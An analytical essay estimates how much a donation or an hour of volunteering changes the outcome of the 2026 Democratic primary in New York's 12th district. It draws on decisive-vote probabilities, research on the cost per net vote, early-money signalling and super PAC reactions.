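If the forecast of the vote margin is a bell curve, narrowing it raises the probability that one vote is decisive until the standard deviation equals the expected lead, and narrowing it further lowers that probability. Early in a campaign, when the forecast is wide, a donation to a candidate who is 15 points behind can therefore be nearly as effective as a donation in a tied race. By the final week, it may have almost no effect.

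Suppose a donor first forecasts that the candidate will lose by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The decisive-vote probability is then about 1 in 49,000. A poll later shows the candidate 3 points behind, and the donor gives it a standard deviation of 10 points to allow for undecided voters and late changes of mind. The donor combines the two, weighting each by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so the poll counts for more than three times as much as the earlier forecast. The new forecast is a loss by 4.5 points with a standard deviation of 9, and the decisive-vote probability more than doubles, to 1 in 23,000. If the poll had shown a 20-point deficit, the probability would have fallen to about 1 in 150,000.

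The 10-point allowance needs to be much larger than the poll's sampling error. If a poll of 500 people puts two candidates at 30% and 27%, random sampling alone gives the lead a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. A donor who relied only on this figure would be far too confident about how close the race was.

Prediction markets are harder to use because a price gives the chance of winning, not the margin. A price of 50% might mean that traders expect a very close result, or that they expect a comfortable win but don't know whose. When the markets gave Bores a 38% chance of winning, Smith still thought there was a good chance that the margin would be relatively comfortable either way.

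With a bell-curve forecast, we can use the price to calculate how many standard deviations the expected margin is from a tie, but we need a separate estimate of the standard deviation. We can also work backwards from the chance of winning and the decisive-vote probability to the standard deviation that would make them consistent. The table shows the result for three dates.

| Date and source | Bores's chance of winning | Decisive-vote probability | Implied standard deviation of the margin |
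|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Neyman | 20% | 1 in 62,000 | 17,400 votes |
| April 2026, Neyman | 30% | 1 in 42,000 | 14,600 votes |
| June 2026, Smith and markets | 38% | 1 in 25,000 | 9,500 votes |

The improvement in Bores's chances from 20% to 38% would by itself have raised the decisive-vote probability by only 36%. Most of the increase came from the narrower forecast. With 90,000 voters, a standard deviation of 9,500 votes is between 10 and 11 percentage points, so a lopsided result is still quite possible.

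A donor following a race can therefore mostly ignore small movements in the market price. For the same standard deviation, a vote is only 11% more likely to be decisive when the candidate has a 40% chance of winning than when the chance is 30%. The price matters more when it is very low. A fall from 20% to 5% would cut the probability of a decisive vote by nearly two thirds.

### How common are very close primaries?

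These forecasts all depend on someone's judgement about one race. As a check, Smith reports that about 2% of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer. The figure excludes California, Washington and Louisiana because they don't hold separate party primaries. People with experience in politics told Smith that the details of a race are far more informative than this base rate. He agreed that those details should be considered, but said that outsiders find forecasts hard to verify and can use a base rate as a sanity check.

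Neyman's uniform model puts the chance of a margin within 100 votes at about 0.4%, about a fifth of the base rate. The model assumes that every margin from 0 to 30 percentage points is equally likely. With 90,000 voters, 100 votes is 0.11 of a percentage point, so the chance is 0.11 ÷ 30. His Dirichlet model gives about the same result.

Turnout could explain all of this gap. A margin of 100 votes is a larger share of a smaller electorate, and Gelman and colleagues found that margins in percentage points barely depend on the number of voters. With the 17,000 voters that New York's 12th district had in 2016, the uniform model gives a 2% chance of a margin under 100 votes, which matches Smith's figure.

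The top two candidates are also usually closer together in a larger field. Suppose that k candidates are running and every division of the vote among them is equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 1). The chance that the winner leads by less than a small fraction e of the vote is then about (k − 1) × e.

| Field and turnout | Chance of a margin under 100 votes |
|---|---|
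| Uniform 0 to 30 points, 90,000 voters | 0.4% |
| Uniform 0 to 30 points, 45,000 voters | 0.7% |
| Uniform 0 to 30 points, 17,000 voters | 2.0% |
| Seven evenly matched candidates, 90,000 voters | 0.7% |
| Seven evenly matched candidates, 30,000 voters | 2.0% |

A larger field by itself raises the chance only modestly. With seven evenly matched candidates, the chance is 1.8 times as high as in Neyman's uniform model. Reaching 2% with 90,000 voters would take nineteen such candidates. Few primaries have close to that many serious contenders, so low turnout is probably the main explanation.

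The choice of races could push the base rate either way. Some open-seat primaries have a clear favourite who wins by 40 points, which the uniform model rules out. If a third of primaries had margins above 30 points, the model's 0.4% would fall to about 0.25%, and the gap to explain would be wider. On the other hand, few people vote in the weaker party's primary in a safe seat, so tiny margins should be more common there, but the winner has almost no chance of reaching Congress. If Smith's 2% includes many of these races, it overstates how often a donor could affect who gets a seat. Smith's text doesn't give the dataset or the years, so this is hard to judge. In a sample of 400 primaries, 2% would be only eight races.

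Applying the 2% directly to Bores would make donating to him look very cost-effective. If 2% of primaries end within 100 votes, each of the top two candidates has about a 1% chance of losing that narrowly. If Bores has a 2/3 chance of being in the top two, one more net vote would change the result about 1 time in 15,000. At Neyman's $300 per net vote, raising his chance of winning by one percentage point would then cost about $45,000, compared with $190,000 in Neyman's own calculation from advertising alone.

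That estimate does not adjust for turnout in the 12th district. If the primaries behind the 2% figure typically had 30,000 voters, a race with 90,000 would be about a third as likely to end within 100 votes. The probability that one vote decides the race would fall to 1 in 45,000, and the cost would rise to about $135,000 per percentage point. The 30,000 figure is an assumption, so this is only an illustration, but the adjustment would explain most of the difference from Neyman's 1 in 62,000.

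## What does one more vote cost?

The other input to the vote-margin model is the cost per net vote. A donor who thinks a vote costs $300 when it costs $600 will expect the gift to have twice its actual effect. Dickens found that this input adds the most uncertainty to Neyman's estimate.

Neyman started from the rule of thumb that in a primary without much media attention, a campaign can win one more voter by spending another $100 on advertisements and flyers. He said he had no good source for it. He based it partly on his sense of how much congressional primaries cost and how much advertising helps, and partly on figures that experts mention casually. He thought most of the costs per vote published online were far too low, and he warned readers not to trust his own figure very much either.

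Neyman then tripled the $100 for New York's 12th district. A factor of 1.5 was for the extra money in the race. The district's residents are among the richest in the country, so he expected well-funded candidates, and a campaign's three-millionth dollar does less than its one-millionth. The other factor of two was for television, which is expensive in New York because a broadcast advertisement reaches the whole metropolitan area, where most viewers cannot vote in the district. A quick search suggested that television advertising cost ten times as much there as elsewhere, but he used a smaller factor because a campaign can buy other kinds of advertising. Congressional campaigns do shift money from broadcasting into mail where television costs more. Neyman said the resulting $300 could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

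Part of the uncertainty is whether the cost of roughly $300 is per net vote or per person persuaded. Neyman expected advertising mostly to persuade people who would have voted anyway. Many of them would otherwise have backed Bores's strongest rival, and persuading one of those people would add two net votes. In one note, he treats persuading 0.6 people as equivalent to gaining one net vote, so at $300 per net vote, each persuaded person costs $500. In another note, he says that persuading one person costs $300–350, which would make a net vote cost only about $200. The calculation uses the more cautious $300 per net vote.

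### Why spending records give the wrong price

The simplest way to estimate what a vote costs is to divide a campaign's spending by the votes it received. The *2022 Midterms Cost Per Vote Analysis* by AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, does this for the 2022 elections. Democrats spent $27 on advertising per vote in races rated as likely Democratic wins and $41 in races rated as leaning Democratic. Both parties spent the most per vote in toss-ups.

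These figures are well below $100 because most of those people would have voted for their party's candidate without seeing any advertising. The average also doesn't show how many votes additional money would gain. Suppose a primary campaign spends $3 million and gets 27,000 votes, an average of $111 each. If it would have got 22,500 votes with half the money, the second $1.5 million gained only 4,500 votes, at $333 each. A donor adding to the campaign's funds should use a figure like $333.

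Comparing candidates who spent a lot with candidates who spent little is also misleading. The highest spender is often said to win about 90% of House races, but many of those races were never in doubt. According to LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*, the candidates in a safe seat spend about $500,000 combined on average, compared with more than $2.5 million in a toss-up. In a safe seat, the incumbent can raise a modest sum, outspend a rival who has almost nothing, and win for reasons unrelated to money.

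The bias can go in either direction. Donors prefer challengers who look likely to do well, so challengers with more money get more votes even if the money has no effect. Incumbents raise and spend more when they are in danger of losing, so the incumbents who spend the most often do worst, even if every dollar helps them.

Researchers have argued for decades about how to correct for this. Green and Krasno, studying the 1978 House elections, used what each incumbent had spent in the previous election as a measure of spending that did not depend on how threatened the incumbent was that year. They concluded that earlier researchers had underestimated the effect of incumbents' money. Jacobson disputed their method and offered new evidence for the usual finding that challengers' spending matters more. Past spending is not fully independent of the current threat, because an incumbent who was vulnerable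 at the last election may still be vulnerable at this one.

### Estimates from past elections

*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt 1994) compared House elections in which the same two candidates met more than once. Subtracting one result from the other removes the effects of candidate quality and district leaning that stayed the same between contests. Those effects therefore cannot explain why a challenger who spent more the second time got more votes.

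Levitt found that spending had an extremely small effect, whoever spent the money. His estimates for challengers were about a tenth of those in previous studies. If an earlier study implied that a challenger could buy a vote for $50, Levitt's correction would raise the price to about $500. The method does not remove all bias, because a scandal between the two elections would change both the votes and the fundraising. Challengers who run again after losing are also an unusual group. But the large drop shows that much of the apparent effect of money was the effect of being a stronger candidate.

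In *Votes or Money?* (2007), Bombardini and Trebbi inferred the price of a vote from the behaviour of interest groups, which can offer a politician campaign contributions or the votes of people who work in their industry. If groups with many local workers contribute less, the size of the reduction suggests how many dollars a politician considers equal to one vote. Using donations and local employment in each industry, they estimated that an additional vote costs $100 to $400, depending on the district. The published version (2011) gives an average of $145.

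Dickens cited the $145 estimate in support of Neyman's rule of thumb and concluded that $100 was reasonable for an average race. The estimate supports the rule less strongly than the similar figures suggest. It comes from elections between 1990 and 2000, and prices have roughly doubled since the middle of that decade, so $145 then would be about $300 now. Those were also general elections, where votes should be harder to win than in a primary. Finally, the estimate measures the price that groups and politicians acted on, which may differ from the true price.

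Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, studied House elections from 2002 to 2018 using two sources of changes in spending that had nothing to do with the district. The first was changes in out-of-state donors' incomes. If these donors earn less, a committee has less to spend, but voters in the district have no new reason to dislike its candidate, so a fall in the candidate's vote is more likely to be an effect of the lost spending. The second was differences in how politically varied the donors were, because a varied group is harder to raise money from.

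Cox found that in general elections, spending about $438,000 more raises the ratio of a candidate's votes to nonvoters by 21%. In a district of 500,000 eligible adults where each of two candidates gets a quarter of them and the rest stay at home, that spending would add about 25,000 net votes, at roughly $18 each. This would shift the margin by nearly ten points for less than half a million dollars, which is hard to believe in races where both sides already spend millions. Cox advises against reading the figure in isolation, since opponents would probably respond.

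Cox's comparison of spending by candidates and super PACs is more useful to a donor. In general elections, candid、ates' spending had about three times the effect of the same amount spent by super PACs, although the margins of error overlap. In Democratic primaries, candidates' spending clearly had more effect, while the effect of super PAC spending was small and uncertain. In Republican primaries, the two had similar effects. Cox suggests that candidates' ads stay closer to the campaign's message and are less often negative, and that candidates pay lower advertising rates.

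The estimates for primaries need more caution than those for general elections. Cox's main primary estimates don't use the donor-income method, because fewer donors give in primaries and the method is weaker there. They control for many features of the district and the candidate, but donors' preference for likely winners could still make money look more effective than it is.

### Experiments in general elections and primaries

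An experiment avoids these problems by choosing at random who hears from a campaign. Gerber's *Does campaign spending work?* (2004) reports five experiments on campaign mail that he ran with candidates in Connecticut and New Jersey. The table gives the results as summarised in *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

| Election | Who sent the mail | Households in the experiment | Effect on the sender's result |
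|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey Assembly | two incumbents | 19,554 | none |
| Connecticut House | incumbent | 3,422 | none |
| Connecticut mayor | challenger | 9,900 | one more vote of margin per 12 households mailed |
| Congressional primary | incumbent | 38,155 | margin up by 2.7 percent |
| Congressional general election | incumbent | 93,189 | none |

The two congressional elections provide the cleanest comparison. In both, Gerber randomly assigned whole wards to get the mail or not, then compared the official vote totals. The mail helped in the primary but not in the general election.

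If the 2.7 percent in the primary result means percentage points, a campaign would gain one net vote for every 37 households it mailed, assuming one primary voter per household, or for every 74, assuming one voter per two households. At an assumed $3 per household for a series of mailings, the cost is roughly $110 to $220 per net vote, close to Neyman's $100 for an ordinary primary. But the primary result comes from a single race, in which the incumbent was expected to win easily.

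On the same assumption, the mayoral challenger gained a net vote for $36. Dickens thought this price was implausibly low. Gerber measured the effect in that race with a post-election telephone survey, which depends on people reporting their votes accurately. The challenger was also attacking an incumbent in a local race, where a few letters may have been much of the campaign material voters saw.

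The poor results for incumbents' campaigns in general elections are less discouraging for other candidates. Gerber argues that an incumbent who cares about winning, but not about the margin, will usually run a campaign that adds very little to the vote. Such a candidate may spend heavily as insurance against an unlikely defeat. Spending should matter more in competitive races, and open primaries are often competitive.

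The largest collection of experiments points to the same difference between primaries and general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 existing field experiments and added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election. The two sides cancelling each other out does not explain this result, because the experiments compared people whom a campaign contacted with similar people whom it did not, and the opposing campaign could not tell the two groups apart.

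Campaigns did have meaningful persuasive effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, most voters already know which party they prefer, and new facts about the candidates rarely outweigh that preference. Voters have also usually learned the important facts from the media by election day. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters need another basis for choosing, which an advertisement or a conversation may provide.

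Early persuasion also tends to fade. When campaigns contacted people long before a general election, surveys soon afterwards often showed an effect, but it had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman thought the same might happen in primaries. A campaign therefore has reason to save its advertising for the last few weeks. If it does, a donation in October would buy much the same late advertising as one in April, and any extra value of the October donation would have to come from something else, such as endorsements.

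Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television advertising, where other comparisons are more favourable. In general elections from 2000 to 2018, one more airing of an advertisement shifted the vote two to four times as much in races for the House, the Senate or governor as in presidential races, and ten to nineteen times as much in races for less prominent state offices, such as attorney general. These figures come from comparing counties that saw different amounts of advertising, including neighbouring counties in different television markets. The advertisements mostly changed opinions of the candidates rather than who turned out, and they had more effect in less prominent races because voters knew less about the candidates.

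A congressional primary meets both conditions, since the candidates are little known and no party label separates them. One commenter on Neyman's estimate guessed that a net vote in a toss-up general election costs about $2,500 in television advertising, 25 times Neyman's figure for an ordinary primary. The commenter reasoned that few voters in a general election are open to persuasion.

The next table compares the estimates. The mail conversions use the assumed $3 per household, and the Cox conversion uses the invented district above.

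| Source | Election | Cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman's rule of thumb | primary with little media attention | $100 |
| J-PAL, mail | congressional primary | $110–220 |
| J-PAL, mail | mayoral election, challenger | $36 |
| Bombardini and Trebbi | congressional general elections, 1990s | $100–400 |
| Cox, candidate spending | House general elections | about $18 |
| Kalla and Broockman, mail, calls and canvassing | general elections | no average effect |
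| Commenter's guess, television | toss-up general election | $2,500 |

The evidence gives good reason to think votes are cheaper in primaries than in general elections, but it is much weaker on how much they cost. The $110–220 estimate comes from one experiment more than twenty years ago and an assumed cost of mail, so we can't tell from it whether $100 is right for a typical primary today, let alone whether $300 was right for Manhattan.

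### Where returns diminish

Neyman's $100 estimate was for a primary without much media attention, but the race in the 12th district soon drew more. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, named Bores its main target in November 2025. By April it had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had said he would spend $5 million in support of Lasher. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman raised his estimate of the cost per net vote from $300 to about $700, mainly because of such spending and Bores's own fundraising.

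The argument for diminishing returns is that a campaign uses its best opportunities first. It starts with the voters who are easiest to persuade, and its later advertisements increasingly reach people who have seen the earlier ones. Smith disagrees, under the heading "Returns don't really diminish". The district has about a thousand blocks, and Smith thinks it could take one canvasser for every 20 blocks before voters tired of them. That would need a hundred people a day, allowing for breaks. Canvassers sent to less promising spots were winning almost as many votes per hour as those at all but the very best spots.

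He makes a similar case about money. The contribution limit keeps campaigns from raising much, and he thinks they have productive uses for far more. He found that many voters knew only a few superficial things about the candidates, even in a race saturated with advertising. He also thinks the campaign was too frugal. For example, he thinks spending $10 more per person on snacks and cold water for a shift of 20 volunteers would yield at least one extra hour of good canvassing. At his rate of a third of a vote per hour for a good canvasser, that $200 would buy a third of a vote, or one vote for $600. This is somewhat cheaper than the $875 per vote implied by his own estimate for donations.

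The disagreement depends partly on how much extra money we consider. Cox's model includes diminishing returns by assuming that a committee's influence on voters grows with the square root of its spending, a relationship Cox chose rather than estimated. Under this assumption, the cost of the next vote also grows with the square root of spending. The table illustrates this, starting from Neyman's $300 per vote and assuming that figure applies to a campaign that has spent $3 million.

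| Campaign's spending so far | Cost of the next net vote |
|---|---|
| $1 million | $170 |
| $3 million | $300 |
| $3.35 million | $317 |
| $6 million | $420 |
| $12 million | $600 |
| $16 million | $690 |

A hundred more donations of $3,500 would take a campaign from $3 million to $3.35 million and raise the price of a vote by only 6%. Smith is therefore right that a donor, or even a large group of donors, can mostly ignore the effect of their own donations on the price. But the total amount in the race still matters, since a campaign with $12 million would pay twice as much for the next vote as one with $3 million. On the same curve, a vote costs about 1.7 times as much at $3 million as at $1 million, which is close to the factor of 1.5 that Neyman allowed for a well-funded race.

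On this curve, Bores's own campaign would have needed to spend about $16 million to raise the cost of one more vote from $300 to $700. Neyman said only that Bores had raised somewhat more than expected, so the campaign's own spending cannot explain the whole increase. The rest may come from outside groups competing for the same voters' attention, or from returns that diminish faster than the square root. Neyman did not publish a calculation that separates these explanations.

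Smith's estimates also show some effect of saturation. He expected $3,500 to gain more votes in races with less money and cheaper advertising than the 12th district, and he estimated that a net vote would cost about $200 in Iowa's 2026 Senate primary. So his claim that returns hardly diminish fits best within a single campaign, over the amounts its donors could realistically add.

A race can be saturated with advertising, have expensive airtime, or both. Wang (2024), in *Optimizing donations vs. get-out-the-vote*, compared 2024 Senate races by how much one vote and one dollar would matter. An extra vote was most valuable in Nebraska and Montana, partly because few people vote there. But so much money had gone into Montana that viewers had already seen many advertisements, and airtime had probably become more expensive. Montana ranked third in value per dollar, behind Nebraska and Ohio.

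Wang adjusted for the price of showing people an advertisement. One of his readers objected that this adjustment treats every showing as equally useful, when the fifth probably persuades more people than the fiftieth. If so, a state with expensive airtime but few advertisements so far could be a better place to give than a state with cheap airtime where voters have seen dozens. The 12th district in 2026 had both New York's high prices and millions of dollars of outside advertising.

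### Votes from volunteers

Volunteers can add votes without adding to the advertising. In April, Neyman guessed that a volunteer making phone calls or canvassing for Bores would gain one net vote every 5 to 10 hours, but called this guess pretty uninformed. Smith, who had canvassed for the campaign, thought a good canvasser gained one vote every 3 hours and a less good one gained one every 10 hours.

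Neyman and Smith both thought that talking to friends and acquaintances was more productive. Neyman guessed that it gained about one vote per hour. Smith estimated that people who try hard often gain two to four votes in their first few hours of contacting friends, and that very sociable people can gain more than ten.

We can compare an hour of volunteering with a donation by multiplying the votes gained per hour by the cost of a vote. The table uses each writer's own figure, $700 for Neyman and $875 for Smith.

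| Activity | Net votes per hour | Donation with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Calls or canvassing (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*) | 0.1–0.2 | $70–140 |
| Talking to people you know (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*) | about 1 | about $700 |
| Canvassing, less skilled (Smith) | 0.1 | about $90 |
| Canvassing, skilled (Smith) | 0.33 | about $290 |

Neyman recommended that people who value their time at less than $100 an hour make calls or canvass rather than donate, which follows from the first row. By Smith's figures, a $3,500 donation late in the campaign gained about as many votes as 12 hours of skilled canvassing or 40 hours of less skilled canvassing. But in a race where a vote cost $100, such as Neyman's ordinary primary, an hour of skilled canvassing would be worth only $33 in donations, if canvassers there gained votes at the same rate.

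These rates may not be reliable. Smith based them on canvassers' reports of how many good conversations they had and on his own experience. When asked, the campaign's canvassers tended to say they had persuaded about one person per hour. Smith reduced this to allow for voters who were being polite, volunteers who were too optimistic, and people who would have supported Bores anyway, but he had no comparison group to show how large the reduction should be.

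He also published a friend's descriptions of successful conversations, with the friend's guesses at how much each one changed the person's chance of voting for Bores. A woman who had heard mainly attacks on Bores went from 10% to 60% after ten minutes. Several voters went from 45% to 70% in about thirty seconds, after hearing that a major Trump donor was funding advertisements against him. These guesses warrant caution, because nearly all of Kalla and Broockman's nine canvassing experiments found no effect on votes in a general election, though such conversations should do more in a primary.

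One experimental result is closer to Smith's rate. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, and then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. Assuming six conversations an hour, that would be about a third of a vote per hour. But primary campaigns seldom have the resources to run large experiments first, as Working America did.

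Smith's figures for canvassing imply a much lower cost per vote than his estimate for donations. He believed that the campaign paid its best canvassing organisers $30 an hour. If it could hire canvassers at that wage who did as well as skilled volunteers, each vote would cost about $90. With less skilled canvassers, a vote would cost $300. His estimate for donations implies $875 per vote, yet he thought the campaign's spending was within a factor of two of the best opportunities he could see.

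These claims are hard to reconcile unless good canvassers are scarce. They may be, since Smith says enthusiasm matters a great deal and the best canvassers do at least twice as well as the average. A campaign also has to recruit, train and supervise the people it hires, which is difficult in the last weeks before a primary. If good canvassers are not scarce, either canvassing gains fewer votes than Smith thinks or donations gain more.

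Volunteers can also gain votes by reminding known supporters to vote. Smith says more than 70% of people don't vote, so a reminder can be an efficient way to add one net vote. The experimental evidence is more encouraging for turnout than for persuasion, since Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns can raise turnout even in general elections.

The advantage of knowing the voter also has limits. A friend may already support the candidate, live outside the district, or not vote. Smith gives the example of a dinner that takes two hours, including travel, and gains half a vote. A skilled canvasser would gain more in the same time by talking to strangers on the street.

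## Which simplifying assumptions does the model make, and when do they hold?

The vote-margin model can simply multiply using a decisive-vote probability and a cost per net vote because it makes four assumptions: the gift is small compared with the range of likely margins, nobody reacts to it, whoever gets the most votes in the primary gets the seat, and the donor knows how many people will vote. For a $3,500 gift to Bores, all but the second were close enough to the truth. Other people do react, and Neyman's adjustments for their reactions more than doubled his estimate of what a launch-day gift would achieve.

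### Small gifts and large ones

The formula assumes that the probability density is the same at every margin the gift could reverse. This is accurate enough for a $3,500 gift, which buys 12 votes. In the bell-curve forecast that matches Neyman's October figures, the margin has a standard deviation of 17,400 votes, and the density changes by less than 0.1% across those 12 votes.

A super PAC with millions of dollars may move the margin by thousands of votes, and the density can change a lot over that range. An analyst can account for this by dividing the range into narrow strips, multiplying the width of each strip by the density there, and adding the results. If the density follows a bell curve, a spreadsheet can do this in one step by shifting the curve and recalculating the chance of winning.

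The table compares the two methods for an underdog with a 20% chance of winning (the chance Neyman gave Bores in October) and for a candidate level with the strongest rival. Both forecasts have a standard deviation of 17,400 votes.

| Net votes gained | Underdog: simple formula | Underdog: full sum | Level candidate: simple formula | Level candidate: full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
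| 10,000 | 16.1 points | 19.5 points | 22.9 points | 21.7 points |
| 20,000 | 32.2 points | 42.1 points | 45.9 points | 37.5 points |

If a super PAC paid $1,000 per net vote (an invented price), the 20,000 votes in the last row would cost $20 million. The simple formula understates the effect of this spending for the underdog. The underdog starts with an expected loss of about 14,600 votes, so the first votes gained bring the most likely results closer to a tie and make later votes more valuable. The second 10,000 votes add 22.6 points, compared with 19.5 for the first 10,000. For the candidate who starts level, the second 10,000 add only 15.8 points, compared with 21.7 for the first.

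A very large donor to an underdog may therefore do better by concentrating on one race than by spreading the money over several, unless the rising cost of each additional vote cancels the advantage. These considerations don't matter for someone giving $3,500.

### Early money as a signal

The basic model counts only the votes that a campaign wins by spending money. But campaigns publish their fundraising totals, and other people act on them. Neyman explained that politicians and unions prefer to endorse someone who might win, because endorsing a hopeless candidate is a waste and it is useful to have supported someone who ends up in Congress. A large early total may also persuade possible rivals not to run. Bottcher raised $683,000 on his first day, which Neyman described as a state record, and the headlines made him look like a serious candidate. Neyman thought that Bores would benefit in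 the same way if he beat that figure.

Political operatives typically told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He used a multiplier of 2 for gifts made in 2025, choosing the low end because operatives have a reason to hurry donors. He raised it to 2.5 for launch day because campaigns usually announce their first-day total in a press release. A multiplier of 2 means that half of a gift's value comes from the signal, and a multiplier of 2.5 means that 60% does.

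A donation's value as a signal depends on when campaigns report their fundraising. They report every quarter, so a gift on 31 December was worth much more than one on 1 January. The last deadline before the June primary was 31 March, so Neyman's April estimate left out the multiplier.

Signalling also gave value to the second $3,500 of a $7,000 gift, which Bores could not spend in the primary. Neyman put Bores's chance of losing the primary at 80%. If he lost, the donor would get this half back, so its expected cost was $700. It did 50–60% as much good as the first $3,500, which made it 2.5 to 3 times as effective per dollar of expected cost. If signalling made up only 30% of a gift's value, the second half would still be 1.5 times as effective. This calculation assumes that the donor has an equally good use for the refunded money.

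Research on early fundraising supports the direction of Neyman's adjustment better than its size. Bonica (2016), in *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success*, found that the candidate who raised the most money won 79% of contested congressional primaries. A model based on the candidates' experience, education and occupation, with controls for ideology and district, predicted the winner in 58%. These results don't show how much the money itself achieved, since donors prefer strong candidates. The 79% figure also covers all the money raised in the primary, not just early money.

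Bonica's data on lawyers provide slightly better evidence about cause and effect. Lawyers challenging for House seats raised an average of $96,098 in their first 90 days, compared with $44,012 for other candidates. A disproportionate share of the lawyers' money came from other lawyers. Voters think poorly of the profession, and in a survey experiment they penalised candidates for having a legal background. Yet lawyers who run are more likely to win. Early money from colleagues could explain this, but so could better party connections or more skill in choosing which races to enter.

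Case and Porter (2025), in *Conceptualizing and measuring early campaign fundraising in congressional elections*, studied open-seat House primaries from 2010 to 2020. They measured early money in two ways: the dollars a candidate raised in the 90 days after the first itemised contribution, and the candidate's total relative to the race average at the filing deadline. Both measures predicted success. Candidates one standard deviation higher on the first measure raised about $150,000 more between the deadline and the primary, and those one standard deviation higher on the second raised about $66,000 more. Relative fundraising better predicted who won, which fits Neyman's account, in which endorsers compare the candidates with one another.

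The size of the relationship depends heavily on how researchers define early money. When Case and Porter measured it by the first quarterly report, moving from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the predicted chance of winning from 8% to 56%. When they counted everything raised up to nine months before the primary, the same move raised the chance only from 14% to 43%. The 12th district's 2020 primary shows how the definitions can diverge. Suraj Patel, who lost to Representative Carolyn Maloney by 3.4 percentage points, began raising money only in September 2019, when much of the early period by the calendar was already over.

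*Seeds for Success* (Biersack, Herrnson and Wilcox, 1993) found that early money brings in later money for House challengers, especially those who have never held elected office. For these newcomers, early money from any source increased later fundraising from all sources. Among challengers who had held office, only early money from individuals predicted later gifts from political action committees. Bores was a sitting state legislator, so he belongs with the candidates for whom the effect was weaker, although his early supporters were giving as individuals, which still helped. He was also running for an open seat, not challenging an incumbent.

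None of these studies compares a dollar given early with the same dollar given late, which is the comparison the multiplier requires. If attracting other donors were the only benefit, a multiplier of 2 would mean that each early dollar brought in another full dollar. Endorsements could account for part of the multiplier, but the results in the 12th district were mixed. Schlossberg entered the race after Bores's launch, and by April most of the Democratic establishment was supporting Lasher. Dickens thought a multiplier of 2 sounded reasonable but had not researched it. A cautious donor could also run the calculation with a multiplier of 1 to see whether the gift still looks worthwhile.

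### When opponents respond

Opponents can see the fundraising totals too. Neyman expected a super PAC funded by the technology industry to oppose Bores, and to spend more if he raised more. He estimated the reaction to an extra $1 million in donations:

- There was an 80% chance that the super PAC would enter the race even if Bores raised very little. If so, it would respond to the extra $1 million by spending about $300,000 more.
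- The extra $1 million would add 5 percentage points to the chance that the super PAC entered at all. If it did, it would spend about $2 million.

Neyman valued a super PAC's dollar at about a quarter of an early donation, because it impresses endorsers less and the super PAC cannot coordinate with a campaign. The opposition provoked by $1 million would therefore cancel

(0.80 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000) × ¼ = $85,000,

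which is 8.5% of the gift. Two further considerations pulled in opposite directions. Money that the super PAC spent against Bores would not be available for use against other candidates, which reduces the harm. But if Bores lost, other politicians might become more afraid of the super PAC. Neyman thought the second consideration somewhat stronger and rounded the discount up to 10%.

We can apply the same method to other races. If each dollar raised provokes r dollars of hostile spending, and each hostile dollar has q times the effect of a donated dollar, the discount is r × q. Neyman's figures give r = 0.34 and q = ¼.

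| Hostile spending provoked per dollar raised | Discount if a hostile dollar is worth ¼ | Discount if a hostile dollar is worth ½ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.34 | 8.5% | 17% |
| $1 | 25% | 50% |
| $2 | 50% | 100% |

Dickens thought 10% was too low, because money for Bores seemed quite likely to provoke money against him. He had no evidence for a different figure and kept 10% as the central value in his own version of the model. He also thought super PAC money was less valuable than donations, partly because he wrongly believed that super PACs can't advertise directly for or against a candidate.

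The table supports Dickens's concern, particularly for late gifts. Neyman valued a hostile dollar at a quarter of a dollar donated early, and an early dollar at 2 to 2.5 times a late one. A hostile dollar would therefore be worth about 50–60% of a dollar donated late, and the same reaction would reduce the value of a late gift by 17–21%. A super PAC that matched a campaign dollar for dollar would cancel half or more of each late gift.

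Cox provides some evidence that reactions can be large. In Cox's model of congressional elections, super PACs have only muted effects on results because competitors respond to them. But the model covers how campaigns and their allies respond to a super PAC, and a super PAC may respond differently to a few hundred individual donors.

How a super PAC responds also depends on its aim. Leading the Future entered the race in November, so later gifts could not affect whether it got involved. By April, Neyman believed that it mainly wanted credit for a defeat that was likely anyway, to frighten other politicians. A super PAC with that aim might respond little to how much Bores raised. Neyman also thought that the attacks had improved Bores's chances by bringing him favourable press, which would make q negative. That is possible, but Neyman was a supporter and nobody can observe how Bores would have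 done without the attacks, so a donor would be unwise to count provoking them as a benefit.

### What a super PAC pays for airtime

Super PACs often pay more than campaigns for the same advertisement, which is one reason to value their dollars less. Federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate for broadcast time in the weeks before an election (60 days for a general election). According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, this is the rate that stations give their best commercial customers, while outside groups pay the going rate, which might be double or triple in hotly contested markets.

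Most of the detailed evidence comes from 2012. *Price discrimination in political advertising* (Moshary 2020) found that political action committees paid 32% more than the regulated campaign rates in that year's presidential election. *Las Vegas* (2012), by the transparency group Sunlight Foundation, reported that candidates in the city got an average discount of $364 on a typical price of $946, so a candidate's dollar bought as much advertising as $1.63 from anyone else. *Super PACs pay up to 4x more for TV spots*, from the trade publication TVNewsCheck, reported the highest premium, based on stations' own records.

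| Evidence | Outside group's price relative to a candidate's | Airtime an outside group gets per dollar, compared with a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Moshary, presidential election | 1.32 times | 76% |
| Sunlight Foundation, Las Vegas | 1.63 times | 61% |
| Brennan Center, contested markets | 2–3 times | 33–50% |
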